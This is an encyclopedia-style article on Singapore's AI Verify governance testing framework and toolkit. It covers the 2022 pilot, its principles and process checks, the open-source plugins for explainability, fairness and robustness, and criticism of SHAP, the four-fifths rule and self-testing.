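# AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit for AI governance

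## The 2022 pilot, its eleven principles and its process checks

AI Verify is a voluntary Singaporean scheme that companies use to test their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems against eleven governance principles, including fairness, safety and accountability. Two government bodies developed the scheme and launched it as a pilot in May 2022: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital and media industries, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator. The scheme's testing framework is a document that sets out the principles, what a company should achieve under each, and the evidence it should hold. Its software toolkit tests the company's model, records the company's answers to a checklist and produces a report.

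The scheme combines technical tests with process checks. In a technical test, software uses a test dataset to measure a property of a model, such as how far its accuracy falls when the data contain unexpected values. A process check establishes whether the company has documentary evidence of a stated practice, such as a risk assessment.

IMDA and PDPC designed the pilot for what is now called traditional AI. The AI Verify Foundation took over development of the scheme in 2023. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) defines traditional AI as models that make predictions from historical data, and gives logistic regression and decision trees as typical examples. A model that estimates whether a loan applicant will default is another example. Generative AI models produce text, images or other media, and include large language models such as GPT-4. The pilot, launched before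 the wave of public interest in generative AI, made no provision for it.

### Voluntary guidance before 2022

Singapore has no general law on AI. The government publishes detailed guidance that companies can choose to adopt, and existing laws, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, continue to apply. In August 2026, Lim wrote in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that the country had no immediate plans for a general AI law. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, gives two reasons for this approach. The government regards AI as important to the economy and does not want to discourage investment. It also expects that a country of Singapore's size will mostly have to accept rules that larger powers write.

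The main guidance was the Model AI Governance Framework, first published in January 2019 and followed by a second edition a year later. That second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), rests on two broad principles. Decisions that organisations make with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric, meaning that its design and use should put people's well-being and safety first. PDPC turned these principles into recommended practices in four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people concerned. It deliberately used existing ethical principles instead of writing new ones, an approach that carried over to AI Verify. The second edition also added guidance on robustness and reproducibility, both of which later became AI Verify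 principles.

A self-assessment guide, known as ISAGO, accompanied the Model Framework. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) contains it in full. IMDA and PDPC wrote the guide with the Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed. It lists questions with suggested practices beside them. One question is whether the organisation has clearly defined the responsibilities of the staff involved in AI governance. The suggestions mostly open with the word "Consider", and the guide advises organisations against trying to implement all of them. In *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference with WEF* (2020), Iswaran counted 15 organisations worldwide that had adopted the Model Framework or aligned themselves with it.

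A company that worked through the guide learned about its own practices, but outsiders had to trust its answers. In February 2020, the European Commission published a white paper with plans for binding rules on AI, and companies outside Europe could expect those rules to apply to them too. The Future of Privacy Forum believes this influenced thinking in Singapore, along with consumers' growing demand for trustworthy AI and the lack of international standards for assessing AI systems.

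By July 2021, Singapore was developing a first product for "testing and certification", as Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (Teo, 2021). She acknowledged that organisations and regulators had difficulty verifying AI systems objectively. The 2022 pilot did not include certification.

### The launch and the pilot

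Teo launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. It was a minimum viable product (MVP), an early version with just enough functions for users to try it and comment. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), described it as the first of its kind in the world. Software for testing models already existed, and *Singapore’s Approach to Building Trustworthy AI* (Yeong, 2022), a presentation by a senior IMDA official, listed tools from IBM, Google and Microsoft, and a scheme called Veritas from Singapore's financial regulator. AI Verify was new in combining such tests with a checklist of company practices in a government-designed package.

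The ministry named ten participants that had already seen the early version: AWS (Amazon's cloud business), DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI, and the technology company NCS jointly with the Land Transport Authority. According to the announcement, they had "tested and/or provided feedback", so it is unclear how many had run the software on a real system. IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*, published with the launch, only partly clarifies this. The head of NCS described a trial of the alpha version on a transport project in April 2022, about a month before the launch. Google and AWS spoke in general terms of having contributed. All the statements are favourable, and none includes a test result.

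IMDA then opened the pilot to a wider group. Its 1 June release, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), announced an international pilot to improve the product and develop benchmarks with industry. Participants received early access to the framework and toolkit for testing their own systems. They could show the resulting reports to customers and partners, give IMDA feedback that might change the product, and join a community of companies and regulators working on AI testing. According to Yeong, more than 40 companies had expressed interest by November 2022, but this figure does not show how many completed a test.

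*Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, an annex to the launch announcement on the website of what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists the pilot toolkit's limits. The toolkit handled common models that sort cases into two classes or predict a number, mostly using data in tables, and only models of up to about two gigabytes. Its robustness test did not yet work on models that predict numbers.

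IMDA had four aims for the pilot:

- **Trust.** A company would set its own benchmarks for a system and then demonstrate to customers, employees or regulators that the system met them.
- **Fit with other countries' frameworks.** IMDA was working with regulators and standards bodies to match the items in AI Verify to those in established frameworks, so that a company selling in several markets could reuse its work. The US Department of Commerce was one partner in this effort.
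- **International standards.** Singapore sits on the committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that deals with AI. IMDA hoped to collect practices and benchmarks from users and contribute them there.
- **A testing community.** This was to bring together developers, regulators, technology suppliers, advisers and researchers. IMDA planned workshops in which each industry would agree on benchmarks for its own uses of AI.

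The last two aims explain why the agency released the product so early. IMDA had no agreed benchmarks and expected to get them from the companies that used the pilot. Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, described a plan to "crowd-source and co-develop benchmarks" as more companies took part.

### Eleven principles, eight of them assessed

The eleven principles come from international documents, chiefly those of the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). IMDA and PDPC sorted them into five groups, each of which addresses a concern people have about AI systems. The table follows the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the pilot.

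| Group | Principle | Method of assessment in the 2022 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency: people affected by a system receive appropriate information about it | Process checks: policies and messages that disclose the use of AI, its purpose, limits and risks |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability: people can understand and interpret the system's decisions | Technical test: which factors contribute to the output. Process checks: reasons for the choice of model |
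| | Repeatability and reproducibility: the owner or an outsider can obtain the same results again | Process checks: records of where the model and data came from, and of their versions |
| Safety and resilience | Safety: the company has identified and reduced known risks | Process checks: assessments of impact and risk |
| | Security: the system has protection against cyber-attack | No assessment yet |
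| | Robustness: the system still works when it meets unexpected input | Technical test: performance on unexpected input. Process checks: review of what could harm performance, including deliberate attacks |
| Fairness | Fairness: the system does not discriminate unintentionally | Technical test: comparison of outputs with the correct answers, by sensitive attribute. Process checks: how the company chose its fairness measures and sensitive attributes |
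| | Data governance: the company manages the source and quality of its data well | No assessment yet |
| Management and oversight | Accountability: managers properly oversee development | Process checks: internal rules on who is responsible |
| | Human agency and oversight: people keep the ability to decide and to take control | Process checks: the defined role of humans in running the system |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people and the planet | No assessment yet |

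The pilot assessed eight principles. Software tests covered three of these (explainability, robustness and fairness), and the pilot assessed the other five only through documents. For example, a company could complete the safety part without running its model, because the checks concerned its risk assessments and the steps it had taken in response.

According to MDDI, the choice of the eight principles rested on three practical considerations. Each of the five groups had to contribute at least one principle, open-source tools or established methods had to exist for the testing, and IMDA did not want to duplicate the testing and certification already available to companies for cybersecurity and data governance. Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023), in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*, also said that security and data governance were left out because international testing regimes for both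 were well developed. The three officials did not explain the omission of inclusive growth and well-being, but the probable reason is the need for established methods, since no tool could measure whether a credit model was good for society.

### How a process check works

Explainability, for example, has a single, short process check. The testing framework defined explainability as the ability to assess what led to a system's decision, as well as its overall behaviour and its consequences. This definition was too broad to check directly, so the framework broke it down into what IMDA called testable criteria.

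Explainability had two checks. One asked the developer to run a method that reveals which features of the data drive the model's output, and the toolkit supplied the technical test for it. The other required the developer to show that, when choosing a model before any testing, it preferred models that people can interpret or models that produce explanations of their decisions. Developers often have several models to choose from, and the most accurate may be the hardest to understand.

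For each criterion, the framework specified an action and the evidence needed to show that the company had taken it. For example, a company that chose a less explainable model had to write down its rationale, the risks it had assessed and the trade-offs it had accepted. The evidence was the company's internal documentation of those considerations. IMDA called this evidence the "metric", although for a process check it is a type of document, not a number.

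AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows how the results are presented. It dates from June 2023, after the pilot, when all eleven principles had process checks, 85 in total. The report covers an invented company and a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. Under explainability, check 2.1.1 lists the criterion, the action and the evidence. Beside these, the company enters "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable" and has space to elaborate.

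The sample entry is "No". In response, the report's summary pages include a warning that the company may be unable to tell its stakeholders how the model arrives at its recommendations, and that they may lose trust in it. They also include a recommendation to document the reasons for choosing a less explainable model. The entry does not incur a penalty or lower any score. It is only a placeholder, as the file name identifies the model as a logistic regression, one of the easier types to interpret. A real company with such a model could reasonably have answered "Not Applicable".

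According to the AI Verify Foundation, a "Yes" indicates "that there is documentary evidence for the implementation of these criteria". The check records only whether such evidence exists, so a careless half-page on trade-offs would support the same "Yes" as a thorough study. The company makes the entry itself. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly described the pilot version as a checklist of which documents the company did and did not have.

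Some process checks involve measurement. One under repeatability calls for the company to run its model several times on the same input and compare the results, using a statistical formula to decide how much difference to accept. But the company does this work outside the toolkit, and the check again records that the documentation exists. A business partner reading the report can use a "Yes" to identify a specific document to ask for.

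### The disclaimers at launch

IMDA and PDPC attached three disclaimers to the pilot. The Ministry of Communications and Information repeated them, as did *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

AI Verify gives companies a way to demonstrate claims they have made about their own systems, but does not define ethical standards. In the fairness test, for example, the system's owner names the sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, and selects the measure of fairness that suits the use. The toolkit calculates the result, but the framework set no threshold for an acceptable one. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) later summarized this as "no pass or fail". The choice was consistent with the voluntary approach, and it meant IMDA did not have to decide what counts as fair in lending, hiring and medicine all at once.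 A company can therefore complete every test and check with poor results and still hold a genuine AI Verify report.

The scheme also does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from risks and biases. The pilot could hardly have supported such a guarantee, since it did not examine three of the eleven principles and relied on paperwork for five more.

The remaining disclaimer is that AI Verify is for self-testing. A company downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own computers, so its data and model never leave its premises. Yeong presented this as an answer to companies' worries about commercial secrets, and without it firms such as banks might have had little reason to join. However, outsiders who read the report cannot examine the model or the test data. They have to trust that the company tested the version it actually uses, on data that resemble real cases.

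IMDA knew that self-testing would not satisfy everyone. The article on the OECD's site set out a longer-term plan in which independent firms would carry out tests, and certification bodies would approve the firms' reports and certify companies' claims about their models. In November 2022, six months into the pilot, Yeong still listed independent testing as something IMDA was working towards.

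## The 2023 open-source release and the technical tests

On 7 June 2023, IMDA published AI Verify's code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. At a conference in Singapore the same day, Josephine Teo announced the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body that would develop the toolkit with outside companies and programmers.

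By then the pilot had attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi, IBM and UBS, according to IMDA's announcement, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. Like the earlier figure of 40, this is the number of companies that showed interest, not the number that completed tests. The technical tests in the June version covered the same three principles as the pilot's.

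### Why IMDA opened the code

IMDA considered AI testing an immature field that needed the expertise of industry and researchers. Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said that system developers, solution providers and researchers could all use and contribute to AI Verify, and that this would lead to new and better tests. The pilot had already relied on companies to supply benchmarks, and with the code open they could supply tests as well.

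Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at IMDA, gave further reasons for opening the code in GovInsider's *Why Singapore’s approach to ethical AI embraces open source*, an article written by the software company Red Hat, a member of the Foundation. She thought it would be ironic to ask people to trust a toolkit that promotes transparency if it was not transparent itself. Open code lets outsiders check how the toolkit calculates a result. It would also let users in healthcare or finance add tests and report templates for their own field. She took cybersecurity as her model, because open-source communities there update testing tools as new threats emerge.

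### The Foundation and its members

The Foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA. Its seven premier members at launch were IMDA, Aicadium (an AI company owned by the Singaporean state investor Temasek), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. They set the Foundation's strategic direction and decide what the toolkit's developers work on next, so companies that sell AI have a say in which tests get built. Some also had a commercial interest in testing. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium said it was committed to developing independent test laboratories, and IBM said its AI governance product supported the framework.

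More than 50 general members joined the AI Verify Foundation at the start, including Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. GovInsider later reported more than 90 corporate members. By July 2026, the foundation's *What our general members say* included statements from consultancies, insurers, testing firms and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Members do not have to publish a test report, and their statements mostly give reasons for joining.

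### From a model to a report

The steps below are for toolkit 2.0, which the AI Verify Foundation released in April 2025. The company first installs the toolkit on its own computer, usually with Docker, a program that runs software in a self-contained package. The Foundation specified a machine with the Ubuntu 22.04 operating system, more than four processor cores and more than 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Users work in a web browser, which loads the pages from the company's own machine.

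The user then supplies the model and up to three sets of data. The software runs the model on the test data. The "ground truth" data contain the correct answers, such as whether each past borrower repaid. The background data are a representative sample of the population, which some explainability tests need for comparison. One file can serve all three purposes if it meets the requirements.

There are three ways to connect the model:

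- **Upload.** The user uploads the trained model as a file.
- **Pipeline.** The user uploads the model together with the code that prepares its data, for example by converting text categories into numbers.
- **API.** The model stays on the company's server, and the toolkit sends it cases and receives predictions through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data. The AI Verify Foundation was presenting this as a new feature in June 2024.

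In all three cases the toolkit tests the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording the outputs without examining its internal workings. The same fairness test can therefore run on a decision tree and on a neural network.

Next, the user chooses the tests and fills in their settings, such as the names of the sensitive attributes. The tests can run from the browser or the command line. Command-line tests produce a folder of results, which the user compresses and uploads for the report. The user also completes the process checks, either in the browser or in an Excel file.

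Finally, the user selects a report template, or designs the pages by dragging charts and blocks of text onto them. The user can also start with this step. In that case, the toolkit identifies the tests and process checks needed for the chosen charts, and requires only the relevant files. The finished report opens in the browser, and the user can save it as a PDF.

### Plugins

Each technical test is a plugin, a separate component that users can add without changing the rest of the toolkit. A plugin normally contains an algorithm, which does the calculation, and several "widgets", which turn the results into charts and explanations for the report. The SHAP plugin, for example, has one algorithm and five widgets, including an introduction to the method, a guide to reading the bar chart and the chart itself.

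A shared program called the test engine loads the model and data and passes them to the algorithm. Each algorithm comes with a formal specification of its inputs and the format of its results. A bank that wants its own fairness test can therefore write the calculation and a chart, and use the existing software to load files and assemble the report.

Toolkit 2.0 includes a large addition from Veritas, a scheme from Singapore's financial regulator, whose tests for fairness and transparency in finance now run within AI Verify. They include charts showing how a model's performance and fairness change as a lender moves the score at which it approves a loan. The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* reports that, at the launch, a presenter showed that a set-up now took less than two minutes, down from 15.

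### Explainability tests

The toolkit has three main methods for showing which features of the data drive a model's predictions: SHAP, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects.

SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. It uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which shares out a joint gain among the players who produced it. The contributions always add up to the prediction:

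prediction = average prediction + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

A hypothetical model predicts the risk of default from two features, missed payments and debt. The figures here are illustrative. The average prediction across the background data is 20%, and the prediction for one applicant is 40%, so SHAP has 20 percentage points to divide between the two features.

When the method fills in only the applicant's missed payments and takes the debt figures from the background data, the average prediction rises from 20% to 32%. With only the applicant's debt filled in, it is 26%. Missed payments therefore add 12 points if they come first and 14 if they come after debt (from 26% to 40%), an average of 13. Debt adds 6 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after missed payments, an average of 7. Adding both averages to the initial 20% gives the 40% prediction (20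 + 13 + 7 = 40).

With more features, the method averages over every possible order. The number of orders grows quickly, so SHAP software usually estimates the average from a sample. AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* gives 25 background cases and 25 test cases as example settings. The default "global" mode charts each feature's average contribution across the test cases. A "local" mode explains a single case, but the software picks the case at random, so the mode is of little use to a lender that has to explain a refusal to a particular customer.

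A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. For example, the software sets every applicant's debt to $10,000, leaves their other details alone and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for $20,000, $30,000 and so on. The method can create unrealistic cases, such as a student with no income and a debt of $500,000.

Accumulated local effects largely avoid this problem by making only small changes. The software divides debt into narrow ranges. For applicants whose actual debt falls within each range, it measures how the prediction changes between the range's lower and upper ends, then adds up the average changes. If the predicted risk rises by 2 points between $10,000 and $15,000 and by 3 points between $15,000 and $20,000, the accumulated effect is 5 points.

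These three methods show what the model relies on, without using the correct answers. The company has to judge whether the model should rely on it. For instance, a lender might find that its model depends heavily on postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity.

### Fairness tests

For classification models, the fairness test compares predictions with true outcomes separately for each group. For example, a loan model might be tested on two groups of 200 applicants, each with 100 who would repay and 100 who would default.

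| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 90 | 72 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 28 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 28 |
| Would default, refused | 90 | 72 |

The model approves 100 people in each group, so a comparison of approval rates finds no difference. But a person in group A who would repay has a 90% chance of approval, and a similar person in group B has only a 72% chance. Which finding appears depends on the metric:

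| Metric | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 90% | 72% |
| False positive rate | Approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 10% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | Approved repayers ÷ all approved | 90% | 72% |
| False omission rate | Refused repayers ÷ all refused | 10% | 28% |

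AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* lists ten metrics. Eight are the last four in the table and their complements. For example, the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the model refuses, is 100% minus the true positive rate. The other two compare how many people in each group the model approves, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The foundation's guide to choosing a metric swaps the definitions of the false negative and false positive rates.

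In this example only the approval rate conflicts with the other metrics, but in most real cases the others also conflict with each other. Suppose only 50 of the 200 people in group B would repay, and the model approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. It approves 45 repayers and 15 defaulters in group B. The true positive rates are equal, but the approval rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the positive predictive value is 90% in group A and 75% in group B. When groups differ in how often they repay, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy every metric at once.

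The toolkit helps users choose with a decision tree, which the Foundation adapted from Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for detecting bias. The user first names the sensitive attribute, the benefit at stake (here a loan), and the people who should and should not receive it. The tree then has three questions:

1. Does fairness in this case mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions or making correct ones?
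2. Which outcome matters most, such as qualified people receiving the benefit or unqualified people receiving it?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model? The answer determines whether the metric divides by the number of predictions or by the number of true outcomes.

In the Foundation's example, an employer cares most about correct predictions and about qualified candidates getting the job, and a person makes the final decision. In the tree, these answers lead to the true positive rate. A lender that gave the same answers about the first loan model would report a gap of 18 points. If it chose equal representation instead, it would report no gap for the same model and applicants.

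Both choices are defensible, and the tree prompts users to write down their reasons. The plugin has one widget that charts only the selected metrics and another that shows all the metrics. A company that designs its own report can leave out the second widget, so a reader who sees only one metric should ask for the others.

In the GovInsider article, Ong described fairness as similar accuracy across demographic groups. The first loan model would fail this standard because its predictions are correct for 90% of group A and 72% of group B.

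The result also depends on the size and quality of the test data. A December 2025 version of AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs* recommends 100 test cases, because larger samples take longer. An even split would give the loan test 25 repayers in each group. A gap of 18 points would then represent four or five people and could easily be due to chance. Real lenders also lack repayment data for the people they rejected.

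The decision tree works only for classification. A separate plugin compares predictions between groups for models that predict a number, such as an interest rate.

### Robustness tests

The robustness test measures a model's accuracy on the original data and again on an altered version of the data. The first loan model's predictions are correct for 324 of its 400 applicants, or 81%. If they were correct for only 240 after the alteration, its accuracy would be 60%, and the report would show the two percentages side by side. These figures are illustrative.

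AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes a boundary attack, in which the software adds a large amount of random noise to a case until the model gets it wrong. The software then gradually removes noise, keeping the model's answer wrong, until the case resembles the original. Because the software searches for errors, low accuracy on such data does not mean that the model will do equally badly with ordinary mistakes in its input.

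The Foundation developed this test for images and advises caution with tabular data, on which it has not tested the method well. This caution applies to lenders, whose data are normally in tables. A small change to a few pixels leaves a photograph recognisable, but random noise in a loan application may produce a combination of details that no real applicant could have.

The toolkit also tests image models against simulated everyday problems at different levels of severity. These tests add rain, fog or snow, apply six kinds of blur, change the brightness or contrast, compress the picture, or add several kinds of noise. The results are easier to interpret than those of a boundary attack because they show which conditions make a model less accurate. For example, a model for traffic cameras might be accurate on clear pictures but perform poorly in simulated fog.

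### Supported models and later versions

The 2023 release handled common models for classification and for predicting numbers, with most tabular and image data. The models had to be trained through supervised learning, meaning on examples with known answers. The exact list of supported models depends on the software library a company used to build its model. The table combines the AI Verify Foundation's *Accessing AI Model* (June 2024 version), quick-start guide (April 2025) and *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* (February 2026 version).

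| Date | Libraries for an uploaded model | Libraries for an uploaded pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | LightGBM, scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost | scikit-learn |
| April 2025 (toolkit 2.0) | The same four and PyTorch | scikit-learn |
| February 2026 | The same five and Keras | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch |

In both June 2024 and February 2026, a model uploaded without a pipeline could use only tabular data, so a company with an image model had to upload a pipeline. The API accepted models from any library, but also only with tabular data.

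The documentation for toolkit 2.0 is inconsistent. The quick-start guide limits pipelines to scikit-learn, while AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* lists PyTorch pipeline support as a new feature. The guide also lists multiclass classification models, but the *FAQs* of December 2025 mention only binary classification and regression models. A company with a PyTorch pipeline or a multiclass model would have to try it in the toolkit to find out whether it works.

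In December 2025, the file size limit was 4 GB each for the model and the test data, compared with about 2 GB for a model in the pilot. Using the API avoids the limit on uploading models. Tabular data can be in CSV files or the format used by pandas, a common data library, but not in Excel files. Images can be JPEG or PNG files. Users have to convert text categories into numbers before testing, or include the conversion in a pipeline.

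The library version also matters, because a model saved with one version may not load in another. Toolkit 2.0 specified scikit-learn 1.2.2 in April 2025. By version 2.2.1, the test engine required scikit-learn 1.5.2, according to DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine*.

piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine* (2024) dates the test engine's version 2.0.0 to 17 April 2025 and version 2.1.0 to 28 August 2025. Version 2.2.1 followed on 20 March 2026. These updates broadened the range of traditional models that companies could test, while the Foundation developed a separate tool for language models.

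## Limits found by users and critics

### Systems the toolkit could not test

By early 2024, the AI Verify Foundation had published accounts from three users: IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA, which sells recruitment software. One of them had difficulty testing a human resources chatbot with the early version because the toolkit did not support that type of model. AI Verify's tests require separate features and single correct answers, which the free text that a chatbot takes in and produces does not have.

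The toolkit also had no tests for forecasts over time, such as next week's electricity demand. It accepted image models only in a scikit-learn pipeline, although developers normally build neural networks for images with other libraries. Companies could avoid the library limits by using the API, but the instructions covered only the settings inside AI Verify, so companies had to work out their own side of the connection.

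The Foundation has since fixed much of the problem for images, as the toolkit now accepts pipelines from Keras and PyTorch. The toolkit still does not handle text. The Foundation offers a separate tool for language models, Project Moonshot, which its *AI Tester Accreditation* lists among its products. A bank that uses one model to assess loans and a chatbot to explain the decisions therefore needs both tools.

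### Few contributors and thin accounts

IMDA made the code open source partly to attract outside programmers. In early 2024, the project had 14 active contributors on GitHub, not counting two automated accounts, and they changed the code infrequently. The project was also less visible there than other open-source libraries for AI governance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI Verify, because its code had been public for less than a year and rivals such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 were several years older. Those libraries are also for data scientists, who write code and may contribute some. AI Verify is partly for risk managers, who complete checklists and read reports, and GitHub activity doesn't show how often they use it.

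Later figures still suggest a small project. DepScope lists one maintainer and 112 weekly downloads for version 2.2.1 of the test engine, released in March 2026. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since automated systems add to the count and companies that install the toolkit another way may not appear in it. Development has continued, and some of it comes from outside the Foundation. According to AI Verify's notes on the Veritas plugin, the testing company Resaro and the Veritas team at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, helped to build it. IMDA had hoped for such contributions, but a regulator and a specialist firm are not yet a broad community.

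The three user accounts gave little detail about how each company had connected the toolkit to its own systems, or what it had changed after seeing the results. The AI Verify Foundation does ask users, in *AI Verify users*, about their preparation, their difficulties, how long the testing took and any action that followed. But companies volunteer these accounts and the Foundation publishes them, so a firm that abandoned the testing is unlikely to appear.

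Practical guidance was also scarce. The documentation addressed developers, governance specialists and risk managers together, without separate instructions for each. It had no worked examples to show risk managers how to query a model through the API and draw a conclusion from the metrics, or to show data science teams how to build AI Verify into the automated checks on each new version of a model. The Veritas plugin has helped in finance, where the AI Verify Foundation has presented it to developers, risk managers and compliance teams as a single set of tools, but it does little for hospitals.

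### Objections to SHAP

Other criticism concerned the methods. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined 18 AI governance tools in detail, most of them from governments. Seven mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that academic researchers had criticised: SHAP, a related explanation method called LIME, and fairness measures derived from a US employment rule. AI Verify was one of the seven, because of SHAP and AI Fairness 360.

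In the count, a brief mention of a method carries the same weight as software that runs it. Guidance from the Indian government qualified because it briefly mentioned SHAP and LIME, whereas AI Verify runs SHAP on companies' models. Kaye and Dixon catalogued the methods in each tool but did not test AI Verify's results. They found that AI Verify relies on a disputed method, but did not show that it has misled anyone.

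The main objection to SHAP is that it describes a complicated model as a simple sum. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of default for every applicant except those with both missed payments and high debt, for whom it predicts 40%. For an applicant with both, SHAP attributes 10 percentage points of risk to each feature, relative to an applicant with neither. The applicant might then expect the risk to fall to 30% if they paid off the debt, but it would fall to 20%, because the model adds the extra risk only when both features are present. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much paying off the debt would lower the predicted risk.

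The result also depends on which features the developer includes. If a model uses both monthly and annual income, SHAP can split the credit between them, so that each looks less important than a single income feature would.

Many users do not understand these limits. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey of data scientists who worked with SHAP-based tools. Many could not accurately describe what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. This is a particular concern for AI Verify because its reports are partly for managers and business partners, most of whom know less about the method than data scientists do.

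IMDA and PDPC had reason to know about the problems early on. They worked on an explainability project with Open Loop, a policy programme led by Meta, and the project's report noted "several drawbacks of SHAP" in July 2022, two months after the pilot launched. SHAP remained in the toolkit, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it. It works with many types of model, researchers disagree about how serious its faults are, and some of its critics accept that it gives useful insight when people apply it correctly. AI Verify also provides two other explanation methods for comparison and a guide to the chart.

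The objection still holds for complex models but matters much less for a logistic regression, which is already close to a simple sum. Some researchers conclude that companies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, which would remove the need for SHAP. AI Verify's process check on the choice of model also encourages interpretable models, but a company can satisfy it by documenting why it chose a less explainable one.

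### The four-fifths rule

The employment rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 70%, which is below the 80% threshold.

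Under the guidelines, a difference too small to breach the 80% threshold can sometimes count as adverse impact, and a larger one sometimes does not. In June 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as a check that investigators use at the start of a case. Programmers have nevertheless built the 80% figure into fairness software, which companies use outside hiring and outside the United States, where the rule has no legal basis.

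Researchers also object that the rule ignores how well qualified the candidates are. The first loan model in the previous section would pass with a ratio of 100%, despite its 18-point gap in true positive rates. The second model approved repayers at the same rate in both groups but would fail because the ratio of its overall approval rates was 60%.

The evidence that AI Verify applied the 80% rule is weak. Kaye and Dixon found AI Fairness 360 named in a document from the 2022 pilot. They objected to one component of that software, the Disparate Impact Remover, which tries to reduce differences between groups and draws on research that used the rule. AI Verify's fairness test only measures such differences. The AI Verify Foundation's guide to its metrics defines disparate impact as a ratio between groups, with no cut-off, and the specification for the test's output has numbers for each group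 but no field for a pass or fail.

The Foundation adapted its decision tree from Aequitas, another tool that Kaye and Dixon criticised for using the 80% benchmark, but the tree's questions contain no threshold. Veritas is more closely connected to the benchmark, because MAS's 2022 fairness methodology for Veritas refers to the four-fifths rule as a way to measure disparate impact. Readers of a Veritas report should therefore check whether the company has applied an 80% cut-off and, if so, why that figure suits the decision.

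### Results without a pass mark

AI Verify sets no thresholds, which avoids the problems of a crude rule but leaves readers to interpret the numbers. A report might show an 18-point gap, like the one in the loan example, without giving a standard for judging whether it is acceptable.

IMDA had no agreed standard to adopt, because industries had not settled what counted as a good result for a particular use. A fairness threshold would also have required IMDA to choose between competing metrics, of which the AI Verify Foundation counts more than 20. MAS had faced the same problem in 2020. Its methodology called the choice of fairness measure "a context-dependent ethical question with no objective or universally accepted answer".

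Without a threshold, a completed report does not show that a system is fair, or that it is fairer than a competitor's. One lender might report a 5-point gap in approval rates and another a 12-point gap in true positive rates. These figures measure different things on different applicants, so they do not show which lender is fairer.

If AI Verify set a pass mark, a company could adjust its model until it just met it, and customers might take the pass as proof of fairness. Readers of test reports can also set their own standard. For example, an employer buying recruitment software could specify the metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap in the contract, then ask the supplier for an AI Verify report on those terms. This requires expertise and bargaining power that a small business may not have.

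### What the company decides

A company that tests its own system controls most of what goes into the result. Its choice of metric can make a gap appear or disappear, as the loan example showed, and so can its choice of sensitive attributes.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of married men, single men, married women and single women among its applicants, and its model approves them at these rates:

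| | Married | Single | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tests by gender and by marital status each find no difference in approval rates. Researchers call it "fairness gerrymandering" when a model looks fair to each broad group but treats some combinations badly. AI Verify can detect this only if the user names both attributes. The AI Verify Foundation's software then treats each combination as a separate group, and the 40-point gap appears.

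Adding attributes also makes the groups smaller. In this example, an ethnicity attribute with five categories would divide the recommended 100 test cases into groups of about five, too few for a reliable comparison.

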